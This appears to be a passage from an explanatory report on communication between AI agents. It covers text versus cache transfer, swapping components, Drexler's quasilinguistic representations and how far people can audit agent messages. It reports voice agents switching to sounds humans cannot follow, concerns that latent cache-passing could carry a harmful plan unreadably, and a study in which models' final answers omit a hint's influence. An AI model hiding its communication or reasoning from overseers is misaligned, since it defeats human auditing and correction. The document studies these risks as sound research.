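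An employee has to spend time writing down what they know, but a model that reasons in text already has a transcript when it finishes. Sending that transcript to a thousand agents takes almost no compute, but having them all read it takes a lot. A short summary saves the readers' compute, but the sender has to do extra work to write it.

The largest difference concerns knowledge that nobody has written down. David and Foray cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can say, and note that apprentices have long acquired such knowledge by watching and imitating a master. A firm can codify what its employees know or have them teach each other in person. The designer of an AI system can also copy a model's internal state exactly, in the form of its cache, and pass it on, which nobody can do with an employee's. Steinmueller (2022), in *Economics of knowledge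 codification*, observes that new technology can move the boundary between tacit and codifiable knowledge, but copying a cache transfers knowledge without codifying it.

### Replacing and combining components

According to Kimble, one benefit of codification is that it divides knowledge into modules, which makes it easier for firms to specialise and outsource work. Text has a similar benefit for AI systems. The software company could replace its coder with a newer model from another maker without retraining the planner, because the new coder could read the planner's messages. Microsoft's diagnostic panel, for instance, ran on o3 in one version of the study and on GPT-5 in a later one.

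A replacement that can read the messages may not work as well with the other components as the original did. In Suau and colleagues' tests, for example, Gemma read word problems fairly well but wrote them very badly. Developers who replace a component still have to test the whole system and may have to rewrite its prompts.

Text also works between models whose makers keep the weights private. A developer needs both models' internal states to train an adapter, and companies that sell access to closed models generally return only text. A team that combines Claude, GPT and Gemini therefore has to connect them through text unless the three companies cooperate.

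### What people can learn from the messages

People can read what agents write to each other in natural language. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents began a conversation in English, learned that both were AI systems, and switched to modem-like sounds that no human listener could follow. Xie and Alanwar consider the switch reasonable, since human speech conveys only about 39 bits per second and machines have no such limit. But they warn that people can no longer audit a system once it stops using language internally.

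The forum post *Persistent Latent Misalignment, a new dimension of misalignment?* raises the concern that LatentMAS, the method for passing caches between agents, could let a harmful plan pass from one agent to the next without anyone being able to read it. When agents communicate in text, they have to put such a plan into words, openly or in some hidden code, before it can reach the next agent. The post's author knows of no studies that test whether caches carry such plans over long periods. The author expects companies to adopt the method for its performance, though so far its main advantage has been speed.

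Readable messages are of limited use when there are too many to read. The thousand agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem wrote about 2 billion tokens. At 238 words a minute, a typical reading speed for non-fiction, a person reading day and night would need about eight years, even at two tokens per word. In practice, people have to rely on other programs to choose what they read.

Written reasoning also need not report what led a model to its answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested this on 12 reasoning models with openly available weights:

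1. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.
2. It answered them again with a hint added to the prompt, such as a sign that the user favoured a particular answer.
3. When the hint changed the model's answer, Young checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence.

The share of cases in which the reasoning included an acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These rates depend on the method used to identify acknowledgements. In related work, Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

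A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer, though they might leave it out simply because answers are short. Either way, many teams who build divided systems pass on the answers and discard the thinking, so a person who reads only the messages between agents sees the less informative part of what each one wrote.

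### Drexler's language for machines

In *Language for Intelligent Machines*, Drexler (2021) proposes quasilinguistic neural representations (QNRs), a medium between text and raw internal states. QNRs replace words with embeddings, and grammar with graphs of labelled links between those embeddings. An embedding can stand for any word, or for something no word describes well, such as the exact look of a face. A graph can represent any sentence structure and many others. Drexler concludes that QNRs can be strictly more expressive than natural language.

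Many models could use this medium to build a shared store of knowledge. The full report, *QNRs* (2021), also proposes it for communication between agents. Like text, it would be a common code that doesn't need a separate adapter for each pair of models, although every model would first have to learn it in training. Drexler's argument concerns what the medium could express. As with the capacity of hidden states, that doesn't establish how much a receiver would gain from it.

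In the post *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, Drexler expects each embedding or part of a graph in a quasilinguistic neural representation (QNR) to have a fairly distinct meaning, so in some uses people could translate it into ordinary language with some loss. In the worst plausible case, they could tell that an expression was about stars rather than molecules, but not what was being said about the stars.

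A commenter on the post objects that this readability may be superficial. If developers restrict a system to simple graphs with understandable parts and it performs as well as before, the processing that people couldn't understand has probably moved to parts that the restriction doesn't cover. Drexler replies that agents would still need opaque networks for skills such as fluent conversation, and that these would complement the shared store, not replace it. People might then be able to inspect and correct the knowledge agents share without being able to follow how each agent uses it.
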